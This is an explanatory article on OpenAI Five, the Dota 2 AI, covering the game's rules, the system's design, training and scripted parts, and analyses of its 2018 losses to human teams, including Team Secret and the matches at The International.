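# Strategies that beat OpenAI Five in public Dota 2 play

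## How Dota 2 works and how OpenAI Five was built

OpenAI Five was a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. The artificial intelligence company OpenAI trained it from June 2018 to April 2019 by making it play against itself. It lost to professional teams in August 2018, and on 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. A few days later OpenAI opened it to the public in a four-day event called the Arena, where it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games and lost to 29 teams. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the system in detail. Its writers built the system, so the account is first-hand but not independent.

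The games that Five lost make little sense without the rules, so the rules come first.

### The game

Two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own set of abilities. The game ends only when a team surrenders or loses its Ancient, the main building in its base. A team can therefore lose most of the fights, trail in every number on the scoreboard, and still win if it destroys the other Ancient first.

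Three paths called lanes connect the two bases. At intervals, each base sends groups of small computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, down every lane, where they attack any enemy unit or building they meet. Without interference, opposing creeps meet somewhere along the lane and kill each other, but heroes can tip the fight in their side's favor.

Towers guard the lanes. ONE Esports' *Dota 2 beginners guide* sorts them into four tiers. The first stands near where the creeps meet, the second about halfway along the lane, the third on the ramp into the base, and the fourth is a pair beside the Ancient. Towers from the second tier onward can't be damaged until the one before them has fallen, so attackers have to work inward. Behind the third tower stand two barracks, one for melee creeps and one for ranged creeps. When these are destroyed, the attackers' creeps in that lane become stronger,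 according to Hotspawn's *Everything You Need to Know About the Dota 2 Map*. The creeps keep advancing even without a hero.

Heroes start weak and grow stronger by gaining experience, which unlocks and improves abilities, and gold, which buys items. Gold comes from killing creeps and enemy heroes and from destroying buildings, but only the hero who lands the killing blow on a creep collects the gold for it. A unit called the courier, which cannot fight, carries purchases from the shop to the hero who bought them. A hero who dies loses some gold and returns at the base after a wait that grows with the hero's level. Gaming Shift's *How To Play Dota 2* describes buyback, which lets a player spend gold to revive a dead hero immediately. Buyback has a cooldown, which prevents using it twice in quick succession.

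Each team sees only the area near its own units and buildings. Fog hides the rest of the map, including any enemy heroes there. Players can reveal more of the map by placing wards, items that give vision of the area around them. Some heroes can also turn invisible, through an ability or an item, which hides them even from enemies standing next to them. Towers reveal invisible units nearby. Elsewhere, a team needs to buy sentry wards, dust that reveals hidden enemies, or a gem that does the same for as long as someone carries it. Without any of these, a team can lose heroes to an opponent it can't attack.

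Before the game starts, the teams draft their heroes, and no two players can have the same one. Some line-ups fight well early, while others first need half an hour to gather gold. A good draft can decide much of the game before play begins.

### Taking buildings without taking fights

A Dota 2 team wins by destroying the enemy's main building, the Ancient. Much of the game consists of fights between the two teams of five, but a team can also attack buildings while avoiding the players who defend them.

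The main strategy is split-pushing, in which a player attacks buildings in one lane while the enemy is elsewhere and leaves before a fight starts. Suppose all five heroes of team A have gathered in the middle lane to attack a tower, and four heroes of team B are defending it. B's fifth hero is alone in the top lane, where he kills A's creeps, advances with his own, and attacks one of A's towers. If A ignores him, the tower falls and he moves on to the next. If A sends one hero back, that hero may lose the duel. So A sends three, some on foot and some using a scroll that teleports a hero to a friendly building. B's hero sees them coming, escapes through the trees, and appears in the bottom lane a minute later. He hasn't killed anyone, but A's attack in the middle lane is over because it has only two heroes left there against four.

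The tactic is risky because if he stays a few seconds too long, he dies and his team has to defend with four heroes. It works only against opponents who keep answering it badly, by sending too many heroes or sending them too late.

In creep cutting, a hero walks past the front line and kills the enemy's creeps before they reach it, so they never get to his team's buildings. His team's creeps then advance unopposed toward the enemy's towers.

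Creeps matter so much because the game discourages heroes from attacking buildings without a creep wave. Players call this tactic backdooring, and the rule against it is backdoor protection. According to the Dota 2 Wiki's *Effigy buildings*, a protected building takes reduced damage and heals itself until an enemy lane creep comes within a set distance. Gfinity Esports' *DOTA 2* notes that first-tier towers do not have this protection. Its exact strength in April 2019 is unclear. WIN.gg's *This is how and when to base race in Dota 2* gives a 50 percent cut in damage and 90 points of healing per second, but the Dota 2 Wiki records an update that raised the cut from 40 percent to 50, so the figures may differ between versions.

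Together, these two mechanics let a single hero do a lot of defending. If five enemies reach a second-tier tower without creeps, the tower blocks much of their damage and regenerates the health it loses. A hero who kills those creeps, perhaps far behind the enemy team, therefore protects the tower without going near it.

### What Five received and how it acted

Berner and colleagues ran five copies of one network, each controlling one hero. The final version had about 159 million parameters, 84 percent of them in a single LSTM (long short-term memory) layer, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. The copies had identical parameters, but each kept its own running memory and received an input marking which hero it controlled. Teammates in Dota 2 share their vision, so the copies also worked from nearly the same information. With the same parameters and view of the map,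 they had less need to communicate than five people do. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) stressed that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel, though the later design pooled a quarter of each copy's processed input across the team.

Each copy received data through Dota 2's programming interface for computer-controlled players instead of processing screen images. For each decision, it received roughly 16,000 numbers describing the position, health and movement speed of up to 189 units, the state of abilities and items, and a coarse map of the surroundings. OpenAI said it chose this approach because it wanted to study strategy more than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have required many times more computing power.

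Each time it observed the game, Five received all at once the information that a human player has to move the camera and click on things to learn. It could not see through the fog of war, however. When an enemy hero disappeared from view, the network kept receiving that hero's last known state and the time since it was last seen.

Gaps in the input data hurt Five's play. nadipity, an OpenAI team member who opened a question-and-answer thread on Reddit during the Arena, said that the team at first didn't give the networks data on all the trees in the game, and that the engineers took a good while to notice that they were the reason Five never attacked a certain homing missile. OpenAI said that for a time the inputs also left out the zones where one hero's shrapnel rains down, which any human can see on the screen. Five learned to walk out of the shrapnel once its health began to fall, but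 didn't learn to avoid entering it.

The game runs at 30 frames per second. Five acted on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, which comes to about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. Each decision had an action (move, attack, cast a spell, use an item) and, where needed, a target. In the two games against OG, the average number of available choices ranged from 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero.

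The game kept running while OpenAI Five's network processed each observation, so the chosen action took effect four frames later. An unexpected event could happen at any point between two observations, so the total reaction time varied from 5 to 8 frames (167 to 267 milliseconds) and averaged 217 milliseconds. The June 2018 version averaged 80 milliseconds, but that figure does not apply to the 2019 matches. Berner and colleagues cite about 250 milliseconds for people in controlled tests and suspect that people react more slowly during a Dota game.

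Five had an edge in reactions, though a smaller one than many players assumed. nadipity argued that its raw speed mattered less than its lack of surprise. People almost always beat Five to something both sides expected, such as a power-up that appears at a known time, but they flinched when an enemy leapt out of the fog, and Five did not. Whichever mattered more, sudden fights were a poor time to challenge Five.

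### How it learned

Training began from random parameters. OpenAI reported that in the first games the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. After several hours they began to fight over lanes and collect gold, and after several days they played recognisable human openings. At that stage the system played 180 years' worth of games a day.

OpenAI Five was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for what happens and is adjusted to earn more. OpenAI used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization, which makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and keeps each adjustment small. The reward was shaped, meaning that it counted not only winning but also intermediate events that players generally consider good signs, such as gaining gold or destroying towers. OpenAI also subtracted the other team's average reward. Early in training,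 each hero's reward came mostly from its own play, but OpenAI gradually shifted the balance until all five heroes shared every reward equally.

The opponent was always some version of Five. In 80 percent of training games the latest version played itself, and in the other 20 percent it played an earlier one. The second group was there to prevent what the team called strategy collapse, where a system gets better and better at beating its most recent self and forgets how to deal with anything else. Berner and colleagues give the rule for choosing the old opponents. Every past version *i* has a quality score $q_i$, and its chance of selection $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{q_i}$. New versions enter the pool with the highest score then in it. If the old version wins its game, nothing changes. If the current one wins, the old version's score drops:

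$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of past versions and $\eta$ is a small constant, 0.01. Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for some versions playing more often than others, so over many games a version's score falls at a rate that depends only on how often it loses. OpenAI Five therefore keeps playing the old versions that are still hard to beat and plays the easy ones less and less.

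This scheme is sensible, but the pool can contain only what some version of Five has already done. A human strategy that no version had tried would be missing from both the 80 percent of games against the current version and the 20 percent against past versions. OpenAI didn't supply such strategies from outside either, since Five had no human games to imitate. OpenAI made only minor use of human data. When it varied the items that heroes bought in training, it drew the additions from what people usually buy for that hero.

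OpenAI knew about the problem and randomised the training games to widen the range of situations, as it had with earlier agents. In March 2017 an early agent that could beat scripted bots struggled against people, but it began to beat them after the team randomised properties such as health, speed and starting level. Later, a test player who had kept beating OpenAI's one-against-one bot started to lose after the team increased the randomisation. For Five, the team varied the heroes' starting strength, the line-ups and the items. It also varied the health of Roshan, a powerful neutral monster that early versions had learned never to approach.

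One of these measures assigned each hero at random to certain lanes and penalised it for leaving them. OpenAI added it because, at some stage, all five agents had begun staying together in a single lane and fighting whoever came. This brought quick rewards but gave up the gold in the other two lanes. When the team later compared training with and without the rule, it made little difference, so the habit may have faded on its own.

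The network and the game went through more than twenty major changes during ten months of training, so "OpenAI Five" refers to a series of different versions. The version that played in August 2018 had about 44 million parameters. On 26 August, days after the matches at The International, Dota 2's annual championship, OpenAI doubled the size of the LSTM, which raised the total to about 157 million. A script controlled buyback until December. The teams that won in 2018 therefore beat a smaller and cruder system than the one the public played in 2019.

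None of these versions learned from losing to humans, because games against humans were not training data. A group of people that lost on Friday could come back on Saturday with a better plan, and nadipity counted this ability to learn from one game to the next among the advantages that people had over Five.

### What OpenAI scripted

The networks did not control everything. Berner and colleagues describe the scripted components as rudimentary, a leftover from the start of the project, when the model controlled only a few actions. These remained in April 2019:

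- The order in which each hero improved its abilities followed a fixed schedule.
- So did the order in which it bought lasting items, with random variations during training only.
- A simple rule kept each hero stocked with consumables, the items that work once, and stopped buying them after a certain point in the game.
- A hero can carry nine items but use only six, and another rule put roughly the most valuable ones in the usable slots.
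- The courier followed a hand-written program.

The team nearly removed the scripted rule for swapping items. A team member called suchenzang wrote in nadipity's thread that Five had learned to swap items reasonably well, though no better than the script. Training then became unstable in the weeks before the OG match. The team suspected that recent additions were the cause and went back to an earlier version without the learned swapping.

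Five's scripts and its neural network sometimes worked poorly together. Players had noticed Five placing four wards on the same spot, which wastes at least three. A script had bought the wards, and nadipity explained that a hero who received an item it had no use for would often use it immediately, especially if its item slots were full. The network also controlled the use of items that reveal invisible enemies, but it could use one only if a script had bought it.

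Five trained on random line-ups and never learned to choose heroes in the draft. It did learn to predict its chance of winning, and its prediction in the opening moments of a game served to evaluate the two line-ups. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams, few enough to evaluate all of them in advance. At each turn of the draft, a search program then picked the hero that left Five best off against the strongest possible replies. It rated Sniper highly, as people do. It rated Earthshaker poorly because Five had never learned to handle the geometry of the hero's main spell, which raises a wall of rock.

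### The limits on the game

Both sides had to choose from 17 of the 117 heroes Dota 2 had at the time. nadipity said the team began with the heroes it expected the system to learn most easily, mostly ranged ones with straightforward abilities, and added others for balance. One commenter in the thread calculated that the restriction reduced the number of possible five-hero lineups from 167,549,733 to 6,188.

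OpenAI had some evidence that adding more heroes would be less difficult than it seems. In a small-scale experiment, training with 80 heroes was only about 20 percent slower than training with 17. Berner and colleagues caution that this result covers only the very early stages of training and that the slowdown might grow. The experiment also measured how quickly the system gained skill, and a very skilled system can still have a weakness that the right opponent can find.

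OpenAI also removed the Illusion Rune, Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon, which let one player control several units for a time, because supporting such control would have required engineering work. Earlier matches had additional rule changes. In June 2018, both teams played the same five heroes and nobody could use invisibility. Until early August, each side had several couriers.

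The ban on extra units probably helped Five against split-pushing. Players use such units to push a lane while their hero is elsewhere, which makes split-pushing safer and harder to counter. One player in nadipity's thread suspected that a larger hero pool would make Five's trouble with split-pushing much easier to exploit. The OpenAI reply discussed the cost of training but did not address that point.

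## The first losses, to a team of commentators and to Team Secret in August 2018

Five's first public match against strong players took place in San Francisco on 5 August 2018. OpenAI called the event the Benchmark and said it would show whether the system had a chance of reaching the level of top professionals by the end of the month. The opponents were William "Blitz" Lee, Austin "Capitalist" Walsh, Ioannis "Fogged" Loucas, Ben "Merlini" Wu and David "MoonMeander" Tan. All five ranked around the 99.95th percentile of players, and according to OpenAI (2018) four had played professionally. Most now worked as commentators, but MoonMeander still competed. GosuGamers' *Bots decimate Humans in the OpenAI exhibition match* credits him with winning two Majors, which are among the game's biggest tournaments. The players did not train together as a team.

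OpenAI had just lifted several restrictions. Both sides could now place wards, fight Roshan and use invisibility, and they drafted from a pool of 18 heroes. OpenAI had also slowed Five's reactions from 80 to 200 milliseconds and saw no change in how it played. Illusions, which are copies of a hero that opponents can mistake for the original, remained banned. Merlini thought the ban helped Five because it never had to work out which hero was real. He and his teammates first assumed that this was the purpose of the ban. They told PC Gamer, in *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, that they later learned OpenAI was worried that illusions would give Five an advantage, because it could control several units at once with inhuman precision.

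The most important rule gave each player a personal courier that nobody could kill. These couriers brought a steady supply of healing items, so Five's heroes could keep attacking when, in a normal game, low health would have forced them to go home to heal. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) credits the extra couriers with producing Five's "signature high-pressure playstyle". OpenAI did not start training with a single courier per team until the middle of August, after all the games in this section.

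### The two games that Five won

The day began with a warm-up against volunteers from the audience. Five won in less than 14 minutes, having destroyed the barracks in two lanes.

Five chose its own heroes for the first two games of the main match. After the first draft it estimated its chance of winning at 95 percent, although the line-ups looked about even to the human observers. Ten minutes into the game it led by 13 kills to 4. Fogged started one fight that ended with his whole team dead, and the humans surrendered at 21:38 after failing to defend their base. Five had gone straight for the buildings with all five heroes together, without stopping to kill Roshan, whose reward is an item that brings its carrier back to life.

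The speed of these attacks surprised longtime players. Merlini said Five's heroes chased him right as the first creeps met, which doesn't often happen in normal play. Fogged said human teams usually hesitate while they work out whether they are stronger, but Five seemed to recognize its advantage at once and attack.

MoonMeander had said before the match that nobody could beat Five on mechanical skill, so a team would have to use the fog, items and abilities in unexpected ways. The humans had some success with this in the second game. At one point a well-timed Fissure, Earthshaker's wall of rock, cut off one of Five's heroes. A human player would have looked for a way around it or used an item to escape, but Five's hero stood still and did nothing to avoid dying. The mistake may have been due to missing input data, the same kind of gap that kept Five from detecting the shrapnel zones.

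Five also handled invisibility badly. Several times the humans turned invisible to leave a fight, and PC Gamer reports that Five did little to stop them. It also placed wards where they revealed nothing useful. Invisibility and wards were both still new to it. More surprisingly, it was mediocre at landing the killing blow on creeps, even though it received their exact health several times a second.

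OpenAI had already found one cause of the bad wards. When it first trained Five to place them, the same part of the network's output chose both where a hero walked and where it put a ward, and heroes often dropped wards in the direction they were already heading. The engineers suspected that this part had specialized mostly in movement, so they split it into two copies that started out identical and could then learn separately. Berner and colleagues made a similar split for teleporting, because heroes teleport so rarely that what the network learned from it would otherwise be outweighed by what it learned from ordinary spells. The post from the day after the match describes the ward fix as already done, so if the version that played included it, the fix was not enough.

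These weaknesses gave the humans some kills and escapes, but very little that counts toward winning. A hero stuck behind a wall of rock could give them a kill, but one death did Five little harm while its other four heroes kept taking buildings. BGR's *Bots Just Beat Human Pros At 'Dota 2'* quotes a report in The Verge that the humans destroyed no towers in the first game and one in the second. In the second game, Five's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 76.2 percent after the draft to 92 percent in the opening minutes. After 20 minutes, Five had more than twice as many kills as the humans. They surrendered at 24:56, after losing their last barracks and with no buybacks left.

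### The game that the audience drafted

After the match was decided, OpenAI let people in the hall and viewers on the streaming site Twitch choose Five's heroes for a third game, and they picked the worst line-up they could.

Five's line-up included Slark, a hero who becomes very hard to kill late in a game but is weak early on, and the other heroes had similar problems. GosuGamers describes the line-up as "greedy" and "all-core", meaning that every hero needed a large share of the team's gold to become useful. A normal team has two or three such heroes and supports them with others who can fight without expensive items. Five's line-up also had few abilities to stun or slow an enemy. It was an especially bad fit because Five usually won by attacking as a group and taking the lead early, when these heroes were weak.

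Before play began, Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9 percent. The estimate rose to a peak of 17 percent during the game, and the humans won after 35 minutes and 47 seconds. GosuGamers wrote that Five fought long and hard, but PC Gamer called the game a pretty easy victory for the humans. Engadget's *'Dota 2' veterans steamrolled by AI team in exhibition match* attributed the result to help from the audience.

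The third game provides no evidence of an exploit, because the audience had given Five a nearly hopeless set of heroes before play began. An ordinary opponent can't do this, since teams don't choose each other's heroes. The game does show how Five played from far behind against strong opponents, which the first two games could not.

Five played parts of the game badly. Its Slark was often outnumbered, and at times he was safe among the trees, hidden from the humans. Even a weak human player would have teleported home or stayed there until help came, but Slark kept walking out of cover and dying. Five had experience of being behind, since one side loses every game of self-play. Its choices still mattered in training when it was unlikely to win, because the shaped reward penalized each death whatever the state of the game. A bad draft accounts for the loss, but it doesn't explain why Slark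 kept leaving cover.

In the Reddit discussion *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, gwern suspected that Five concentrated on the early game at the expense of the later game. He pointed out that it predicted a certain win from the start of the first game, that it rated the hero Shadow Fiend poorly, and that its training method should make very long-range planning hard to learn. Many viewers had noticed that Five seemed to lack a coherent plan in the middle and late stages of the third game. gwern linked to a long commentary that described many outright errors in that game, including trouble with simply moving heroes around. Another commenter asked whether the early aggression might just be the best way to play. gwern accepted that it could be, but wrote that if it was a flaw, humans could gain a late-game advantage by surviving the first rush.

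The Benchmark's only long game was also the one with the terrible line-up, so it is unclear whether the errors came from the heroes, the late stage of the game or the size of the deficit.

The draft estimates also make Five's two wins harder to interpret. Five had learned to predict results by playing against itself, so its 95 percent estimate for the first game roughly describes how often it would beat a copy of itself playing the humans' heroes. If that estimate was accurate, the draft favored Five in the first game nearly as heavily as it favored the humans in the third. OpenAI later called all three games very one-sided. Three results are too few to check the estimates, but the humans agreed that the draft mattered a great deal. Fogged gave his team about a five percent chance in any game where Five chose its own heroes, and he wanted to see a game that started from even odds.

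The players also disagreed about what would happen against full professional teams later that month. Fogged expected Five to win. MoonMeander thought the professionals might lose a few games at first, then work out which heroes and strategies to use and draw about even.

### The private games against Team Secret

Four days later, on 9 August, Five played three private games against Team Secret, a professional team. It won the first in 17 minutes and lost the next two. Both sides drafted normally in all three games, so these were Five's first losses to professionals in which nobody had sabotaged its line-up. The rules still allowed several couriers, and the game version was the same as at the Benchmark.

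The record of results in Berner and colleagues gives these lengths for the six games:

| Opponent | Who chose Five's heroes | Length | Result for Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark team | Five | 21:38 | Win, by surrender |
| Benchmark team | Five | 24:56 | Win, by surrender |
| Benchmark team | The audience | 35:47 | Loss |
| Team Secret | Five | 17:00 | Win, by surrender |
| Team Secret | Five | 48:46 | Loss |
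| Team Secret | Five | 38:55 | Loss |

No account of how Secret won appears to be public. The record doesn't include the heroes, the score or Five's estimates of its chances, and OpenAI left the match out of its post about The International two weeks later. When OpenAI (2019) announced the victory over OG, it wrote that Five had previously "beaten good pros privately but lost their live pro matches", a description it also applied to AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system. Five had beaten professionals in private by then, but OpenAI's description omits that it had also lost to them in private.

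The lengths are therefore the main evidence about these games. Every game that Five won ended within 25 minutes, and every game that it lost took more than 35. This matches Berner and colleagues' description of Five early in its training, when it preferred large group fights to gathering gold for later. If it gained an early advantage, it often won in under 20 minutes, but if the other team avoided the early fights, Five fell far behind and could not recover. Those losses often took more than 45 minutes. Secret's first two games, at 17:00 and 48:46, closely fit this description, and the third falls between them.

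Surrenders explain part of the gap in game length. The human teams surrendered in all three games they lost. Five didn't give up lost games, so a team that was beating it had to keep playing until it destroyed the Ancient. This would make Five's losses longer than its wins even if the decisive moment came at the same time in both. Surrenders probably don't explain the whole gap, because a professional team that surrenders after 17 minutes has fallen behind very quickly, and a 48-minute game has usually stayed undecided for a while.

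Even so, the game lengths don't show what Secret did. The players may have avoided early fights on purpose, as gwern had suggested a team might. They may have drafted heroes who grow stronger later, or fought Five head-on and played better after a poor first game. The order of the results, one loss followed by two wins, fits MoonMeander's prediction that professionals would lose at first and then adapt, which Five could not do between games. But the same order could easily occur without any adaptation.

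The smaller 2018 network had also had far less training. OpenAI estimated that the Benchmark version had used 35 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. The version that beat OG the following April had used about 770. The system that Secret beat twice had roughly a twentieth of that training, and the courier rules favoured its preferred style of play.

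## The two losses at The International in August 2018

The International took place in Vancouver in 2018, with 18 teams and a prize pool of about 25 million dollars. OpenAI brought Five there for a best-of-three series on the main stage, against a different human team each day. The Brazilian team paiN Gaming won the first game on Wednesday 22 August. A team of Chinese stars won the second on Thursday, so there was no third game.

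Most of OpenAI's team thought Five would probably lose. Synced's *Revenge of the Nerds! Humans Beat Bots at Dota 2 International* (2018) quotes Jonathan Raiman, a research scientist at OpenAI, who said they had put its chances at 30 to 40 percent. The day before the first game, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, wrote on Twitter that several non-professional teams had beaten Five in the past week. In the same post, reprinted in The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018), he wrote that Five had won the first game of the private match against Team Secret while Secret adjusted to its style of play. This supports the view that Secret won its two games by adapting.

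### What had changed since the Benchmark

The opponents were much better. paiN had qualified for the championship but was already out of the main tournament. According to OpenAI, paiN's players had won an average of $350,000 in their careers. The Chinese players averaged about $1 million, and three of them had played together on a professional team.

Five also no longer drafted its own heroes, so it could not use the draft to gain the kind of advantage it had claimed at the Benchmark. According to The Register, OpenAI and the organisers set the line-ups in advance to save time, and OpenAI wrote that a third party had provided them. In The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, Brockman counted this among the main differences from the earlier matches. The change was also fair in one respect, since professionals had little experience of drafting from a pool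 of only 18 heroes.

The change to the couriers drew the most attention. At the Benchmark, the unkillable personal couriers had kept Five's heroes supplied with healing items, so Five lost very little when a fight went slightly wrong, and all five heroes could stay together near the enemy's towers for minutes at a time. The human players had the same couriers, but they had learned the game with one per team, while Five had trained for weeks with one per hero.

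In Vancouver each team's five heroes had to share a single courier, as in normal Dota 2, and the enemy could kill it. A viewer in a Reddit thread started by gwern reported that paiN killed OpenAI Five's courier a few times. Hurt heroes therefore had to wait for healing or walk home, which could quickly reduce an attack from five heroes to three. A script controlled the courier, so the networks had to adapt to deliveries they did not manage.

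OpenAI Five had little time to train with one courier before its game against paiN. On 23 August, OpenAI wrote that this training had begun six days earlier. Berner and colleagues date the change to 18 August, four days before the game. Their record of training steps implies that only about 4 percent of Five's training before the game used one courier.

On 17 August the team moved Five to a new version of Dota 2, with new items and abilities. The next day, along with the courier change, it removed what Berner and colleagues call "cheating" observations, presumably inputs that gave Five information a human player couldn't get. In its post about the losses, OpenAI discussed the courier but neither of the other changes. The version of Five that played in Vancouver therefore differed in several ways from the one that played at the Benchmark.

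### The game against paiN Gaming

Reports of the first game identify only two of Five's heroes, Gyrocopter and Death Prophet. At the start, three of Five's heroes walked in circles while paiN's players explored the map. paiN got the first kill, and the teams then traded kills fairly evenly. About a third of the way through, Five began to win the fights and collect more gold.

According to Synced, Five won most of the team fights and finished with 45 kills to paiN's 41, but it did not press its advantage and kept losing towers. paiN fought Five often, but it could lose fights and still win the game because it took buildings when Five's heroes were busy elsewhere.

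Five's heroes were often busy with Roshan. Killing him earns the Aegis, which revives its carrier, but takes several heroes away from the lanes. At the Benchmark, Five had ignored him and gone straight for the towers, but against paiN its heroes lingered outside his lair and attacked him repeatedly. The Verge's *Humans grab victory in first of three Dota 2 matches against OpenAI* reports that this sometimes earned key heroes an extra life and sometimes left Five's territory undefended. gwern noted that Five even gave up part of its base for Roshan.

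Five's reward function may explain some of this. In the weights that Berner and colleagues published, gaining the Aegis was worth 5 points to every hero on the team. Destroying a tower was worth between 2.25 and 4.5 points, depending on its tier, and losing one subtracted the same amount. Giving up any single tower for the Aegis therefore increased the immediate reward, even if it was a poor trade in that game. The reward was also the same whichever hero picked up the Aegis. The viewer in gwern's thread complained that Five tended to give it to supporting heroes, who contribute less to fights than the main damage dealers. Five could still learn to avoid bad trades and choose a better carrier from their later effects, but the immediate reward didn't encourage either. The team made small changes to the weights during the project, so the August values may have been slightly different.

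Five also wasted some of its strongest abilities. Mike Cook, who researches AI and games at the University of Falmouth and commented on the game live, saw Gyrocopter use a disabling spell on a single small monster and Death Prophet cast her most important spell with no enemies nearby. That spell summons ghosts that do heavy damage and then heal her, but it takes a long time to become available again, so Five might have to fight the next battle without it.

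After 43 minutes paiN led in gold and objectives taken, though Cook still thought either side could win. In the last fight paiN killed all five OpenAI heroes, then quickly destroyed the undefended Ancient. Berner and colleagues give the length of the game as 52:29, while OpenAI's post the next day gave about 51 minutes.

### The game against the Chinese stars

Packt Hub calls the second team Big God, while Berner and colleagues list it as "Chinese Legends". Its best-known player was BurNIng. The humans' line-up included Lich and Crystal Maiden, and Five's included Axe and Lion.

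This time Five was aggressive from the start. The Register's *Game over, machines* describes Five's heroes hunting enemies as a group and heading for the towers within the first two minutes. Five took an early lead of 9 kills to 4, but after 23 minutes the teams were about level in kills and towers. Nearly two thirds of the way through the game, Five lost two towers while fighting Roshan. The humans built a large lead in gold, won the later fights and destroyed all of Five's towers, then its Ancient at 45:44.

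The Verge's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence* attributes the gold lead to one human player gathering resources while the other four kept Five occupied. A viewer in gwern's thread about the game wrote that BurNIng was collecting gold at a tremendous rate. This plan weakens the team at first, because it fights with a weak hero or without him, but it helps the team once his items are strong enough to decide fights. The team can therefore tolerate falling behind in kills early on. Five made no visible attempt to stop the plan, and by the end the hero was helping to destroy Five's team.

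Even so, Five had a chance late in the game. The same viewer described a fight at around 40 minutes in which Five killed four of the human heroes, leaving only Lich. At least three of Five's heroes had used buyback, so its whole team was alive. Five could have sent everyone up the middle lane to destroy the barracks, but only three heroes went, while Axe and Lion chased Lich through the top part of the map.

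They killed him at about 40:12, which left the whole human team dead. But the chase had taken two of Five's heroes far from the barracks. Lion got back quickly, while Axe hesitated near the top of the map. Eleven seconds later Lich and Crystal Maiden bought back into the game, and their three teammates followed almost at once. Four of Five's heroes, some already hurt, had to fight five humans beneath a tower. The humans also held the high ground, and attacks from below sometimes miss. Axe moved away from the fight.

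The humans lost the fight but kept control of the game, because their gold let all five of them return while Five was attacking the base with only part of its team. This account comes from one anonymous viewer, but it gives times to the second and describes moves that anyone could check against the recording. The viewer rated the chase after Lich below the standard of an average player.

### How far the courier was to blame

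OpenAI wrote that it did not believe the courier change had caused the losses, although it had expected the change to make Five temporarily weaker. Raiman was less sure and speculated that Five might not have fully adapted to it. Futurism also suggested that the late changes to the rules might have hurt its play.

The first game gives this explanation some support. Packt Hub reprints Cook's quick verdict that Five was much less aggressive than before and seemed worse than at the Benchmark. One would expect Five to be less aggressive if its heroes could no longer heal during an attack. But the second game used the same courier rule, and Five attacked as a group almost immediately, took the lead and still lost. Team Secret had also beaten Five twice when it had all its couriers. The courier change may well have made Five weaker, but a top team could probably have beaten it anyway.

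OpenAI claimed in its post that Five had "a good chance of winning" for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. The even kill and tower counts fit that claim, but Five's own estimates of its chances can't confirm it. The audience could follow those estimates during the games at the Benchmark, but by Vancouver they had become unreliable. gwern took this as a sign that Five had not recovered from the courier change. Brockman thought the likely cause was that the team had stopped training the estimate so that it could put more effort into Five's play.

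### Training, bugs and scripts

OpenAI's explanation was that Five needed more training and bug fixes, and that the team had to remove the last scripted parts. Brockman added that Five was still improving with more training. Some of its mistakes look like inexperience. Cook saw it misuse the Refresher Shard, an item that makes spells and other items ready to use again. The shard appears only when Roshan dies for the third time, so Five had rarely had the chance to practise with it. Five's wins with these line-ups in October also support OpenAI's explanation, though by then the team had enlarged the network as well as trained it further.

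Scripts may have mattered more than they appeared to. Synced lists bad item choices among Five's mistakes, but hand-written rules chose the items. Until December, a script also decided when Five's heroes bought back into the game, so in the fight at 40 minutes Five's buybacks followed a fixed rule while the humans used their own judgement. The script brought back several of Five's heroes in time, so it didn't obviously fail. The chase after Lich clearly did fail, and it resulted from the networks' decisions rather than a script.

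OpenAI gave no examples of the bugs it had in mind. Berner and colleagues later described another problem in a section of their paper called "Bloopers". The team repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand in the last few days before the event. The learning rate controls how much each round of training changes the network. If it is too high, the network can lose skills it already has, and if it is too low, the network improves little in the time available.

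The team believed that Five was very good but probably not as good as the best humans, so it looked for risky changes that might bring a surprising improvement. Taking risks is reasonable for an underdog with a few days left, because a safe plan would probably lose anyway. But Berner and colleagues concluded that human intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose settings. The team later called this kind of frantic search "designing skyscrapers".

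Berner and colleagues do not report whether the changes made Five better or worse, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the losses. OpenAI's August 2018 post does not mention the changes. Filip Wolski, another member of the team, hinted at the problem after the second game, when he told The Register that the team would probably obsess over whether it had uploaded the right settings.

Wolski said that after the loss to paiN and before the second game, the team reduced the rewards for things like killing heroes and gaining gold, hoping that Five would concentrate more on winning. Raiman had nearly the opposite worry, that Five might already be putting long-term goals so far ahead of short-term rewards that it collected too little gold early in the game. Five played more aggressively in the second game, but we can't confidently credit the new rewards, because Five had less than a day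 to learn from them and the opponents and heroes were also different.

### The argument about long-term strategy

Many outside commentators thought the problem went deeper, though Brockman disagreed. Cook thought Five was very good from moment to moment but bad at large decisions. The Verge reached much the same conclusion in its analysis of the two games. Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, was impressed by how much complexity reinforcement learning had handled, but he thought the defeat showed a need for new systems to manage long-term thinking.

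The best evidence for the critics is that Five lost even though it fought well. It got more kills than paiN but lost its buildings, and it had no effective response when one Chinese player slowly built up a hero. Cook called this slow build-up a natural way for humans to play, but "extreme long-term planning" for bots.

Five's misuse of powerful spells is weaker evidence. Brockman told The Outline that people had seen Five use them badly and concluded that it could never trade short-term gains for long-term ones. In response, he described OpenAI's earlier one-against-one bot. A semi-professional player kept beating it and blamed its losses on its odd habits. A week later the player lost to it and never won again, although the bot still had the same habits. Brockman concluded that the habits were unimportant, because training would otherwise have removed them.

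His story is a good reason not to treat every strange move as a cause of defeat. But the conclusion goes too far for a system trained by self-play. Self-play removes a bad habit only if some version of Five exploits it during training. Otherwise, the habit could remain until a human exploits it.

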